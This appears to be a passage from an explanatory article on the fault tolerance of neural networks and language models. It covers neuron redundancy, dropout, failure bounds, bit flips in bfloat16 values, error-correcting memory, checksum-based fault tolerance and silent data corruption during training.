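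The training method also affects how evenly a network uses its neurons. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. With a standard method, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, it used about 254. Both networks used the same algorithm, but the second tolerated random deletions better. However, its average accuracy on new sums was lower (97.6% versus 99.8%), and it took about twice as long to learn subtraction afterwards because it had few unused neurons.

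#### Why large language models do without dropout

Most developers of large language models have stopped using neuron dropout in the main phase of training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models usually see their training data only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. In experiments on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, those trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

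Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact. One editing method changed facts more successfully in models trained without dropout, which would be expected if those models had fewer copies to change. But a second editing method worked equally well in both kinds of model, and they didn't remove neurons to test for copies. If they are right, giving up dropout made language models better predictors but removed a source of redundancy.

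Elhoushi and colleagues propose a coarser method that skips entire layers at random during training. This is possible because the residual stream carries the vector past the missing layer unchanged. In more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, well-chosen settings saved up to 25% of the training computation without making predictions worse. The resulting models also got worse only gradually when the researchers skipped layers after training. The study didn't cover neuron dropout, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also still work without its few critical units.

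### Deliberate copies and failure bounds

Engineers can also add copies to a network after training. They give the copy the same incoming weights as the original neuron, so that both always produce the same output *a*, and halve the outgoing weight *w* of each:

*a* · *w* = *a* · *w*/2 + *a* · *w*/2

The network computes exactly what it did before, but losing one copy now removes half of the contribution instead of all of it.

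In the earlier wolf example, losing the wildness neuron removed 0.64 from a margin of 0.4, so the network answered "dog". With two copies of the neuron, losing one removes only 0.32, and the network still answers "wolf" by a margin of 0.08. If one copy inverts its output instead of dying, it cancels the other, and the network answers "dog" again. Because the readout only adds the copies' outputs, the network needs four copies to withstand one inversion in this case, but it would need only three if the readout took a majority vote.

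Two copies might be enough to protect some of the critical units in language models, since halving the output of seven of them did little harm in Qin and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. But most of those units are sums over thousands of neurons, so an engineer would have to copy the right ones.

#### What a bound can promise

By El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula for a single layer, the network in the earlier example could tolerate three crashes. Copying every neuron and halving the outgoing weights raises that number to six, but the number of neurons also doubles, so the tolerable share is the same. If each neuron fails independently with a fixed probability, the average loss doesn't change either. Copying does make very large losses less likely, because it splits each neuron's contribution between two copies.

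In a deep network, an error can grow or shrink on its way to the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst-case bound multiplies it at each later layer by approximately

*K* · *N* · *w*

where *K* is the steepest slope of the activation function, *N* the number of neurons in the layer and *w* the largest weight into it. With a slope of 0.25, 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so two layers can enlarge an error 6.25 times. If the largest weight is 0.02, the factor is 0.5, and two layers reduce the error to a quarter.

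The damage can come arbitrarily close to this bound when the failures hit the neurons with the largest weights, the input drives those neurons as hard as possible, and all the errors shift the output in the same direction. Random failures usually do less harm. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) derives a separate guarantee for small random losses in networks where neighbouring neurons behave alike.

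#### The price of full protection

To guarantee that it tolerates damaged neurons, a network must either be more accurate than its task requires or have smaller weights. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that the minimum number of neurons is inversely proportional to the permitted error, so reducing that error from 0.10 to 0.04 takes about 2.5 times as many neurons. Larger networks also need more training data, and smaller weights or a gentler activation function can slow learning.

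Protecting only the most important neurons takes fewer resources than protecting all of them. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) describes an older method, by Chiu and colleagues, that deletes the least important neurons and duplicates the most important ones. Engineers can also run the entire network on three machines and take a majority vote. This protects against any fault confined to one machine, including an arbitrary wrong answer, but requires three times the hardware.

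The failure bounds assume that each neuron fails independently. This is realistic for experimental chips with a physical circuit for every neuron. But an ordinary processor uses the same circuits to calculate many neurons, so one defect can corrupt both a neuron and its copy.

### Bit errors and error-correcting memory

Computers store each weight and activation as a row of bits, so the harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent *E* and seven give a fraction *F*. The value is

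± 2^(*E* − 127) · (1 + *F*/128)

For the number 0.5, *E* is 126 and *F* is 0. A single flip can produce most of the kinds of damage described at the start:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value | Equivalent damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | Slight noise |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | Stronger noise |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | Inversion |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | Practically death |
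| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Extreme false activation |

The last case comes close to El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's neuron with unlimited output, which no network can tolerate. If the huge number reaches the residual stream, the next rescaling step can shrink every other entry to nearly zero. A check that limits activations to their normal range would make this error much smaller.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flipped single bits in 32-bit values while language models ran on a graphics processor, running 500 trials for each bit position tested. Flips in the lowest 13 bits were almost harmless. Between bits 16 and 28, 17–33% of flips caused errors that the system detected but couldn't recover from, while 0.3–1.15% corrupted the result without being detected. Flips in the top two bits were the most damaging. Many of the detected errors may have come from corrupted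 memory addresses, which can stop a program.

#### How memory repairs a flipped bit

Error-correcting memory uses codes like the Hamming code described earlier. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more space. When the computer reads the data, it recalculates the checks. Each single flip makes a different combination of checks fail, which identifies the wrong bit so that it can be flipped back. Two flips in the same 72 bits can be detected but not repaired. Three or more may escape detection or lead to a wrong repair.

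Error-correcting memory restores the original values, but it protects stored numbers, not concepts. It applies the same code to a super weight as to a weight the model could easily lose. If training leaves a model unable to tell wolves from dogs, the memory will preserve the faulty weights exactly. As long as the memory corrects every bit flip, memory errors can't damage the model's concepts, even if its neurons have no redundancy.

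### When the processor is wrong

Error-correcting memory can't detect that a number was already wrong when it was stored. If a faulty processor calculates 2 × 3 = 7, the memory adds check bits that match 7, and every later check succeeds. Engineers call such an undetected error silent data corruption. *ReaLM* (2025) focuses on temporary calculation errors because error-correcting memory can handle memory faults effectively.

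Running every calculation twice would reveal most of these errors, but it would double the computation. *ReaLM* builds on a method that needs less computation, algorithm-based fault tolerance, which adds checksums to the calculation. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its input is (5, 6). The correct sums are 17 and 39. Adding the two rows of weights gives a checksum row of (4, 6), whose product with the input is 56, the same as 17 + 39. If the processor returns 18 instead of 17, the sums add up to 57 instead of 56, which reveals the error.

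A second checksum that counts the second neuron twice can also locate the error. It should equal 17 + 2 × 39 = 95, but the faulty result gives 96. Both checksums are too high by 1, so the error is in the first neuron, because an error of 1 in the second would have changed the second checksum by 2. The computer can then subtract the error and recover 17. The check adds little computation, since a layer with thousands of neurons still needs only two extra rows. Real calculations involve rounding, so the check must allow small mismatches and can miss small errors.

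#### Corruption during training

An error during training can change a model's weights permanently, whereas an error while the model is running affects one response. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faults could produce invalid numbers, brief jumps in prediction error, and lasting changes in the weights. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they reduced the harm by repeating the latest training step when they detected signs of a harmful update.

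Prediction error alone is not a reliable way to detect faults during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model trained on faulty hardware could have about the same prediction error as one from a fault-free run, even as their weights drifted apart. Even if the two models work equally well on average, they may not represent every concept in the same way.

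*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector that repeats part of the attention computation and monitors the residual stream. The table gives the share of deliberate corruptions the detector caught before they could affect the weights.

| Numbers corrupted at once | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The detector raised only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, and a false alarm does little harm because the computer only repeats a step. It missed more than half of the smallest corruptions. These affect fewer numbers but can still be harmful, since one flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous value.

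Repeating a step helps only if the second calculation is correct. *ReaLM* describes permanent errors as relatively easy to detect, but *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* traces most corruption in large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions. A processor with such a defect could produce the same error when it repeats the step, so a reliable check would have to run on a different processor.
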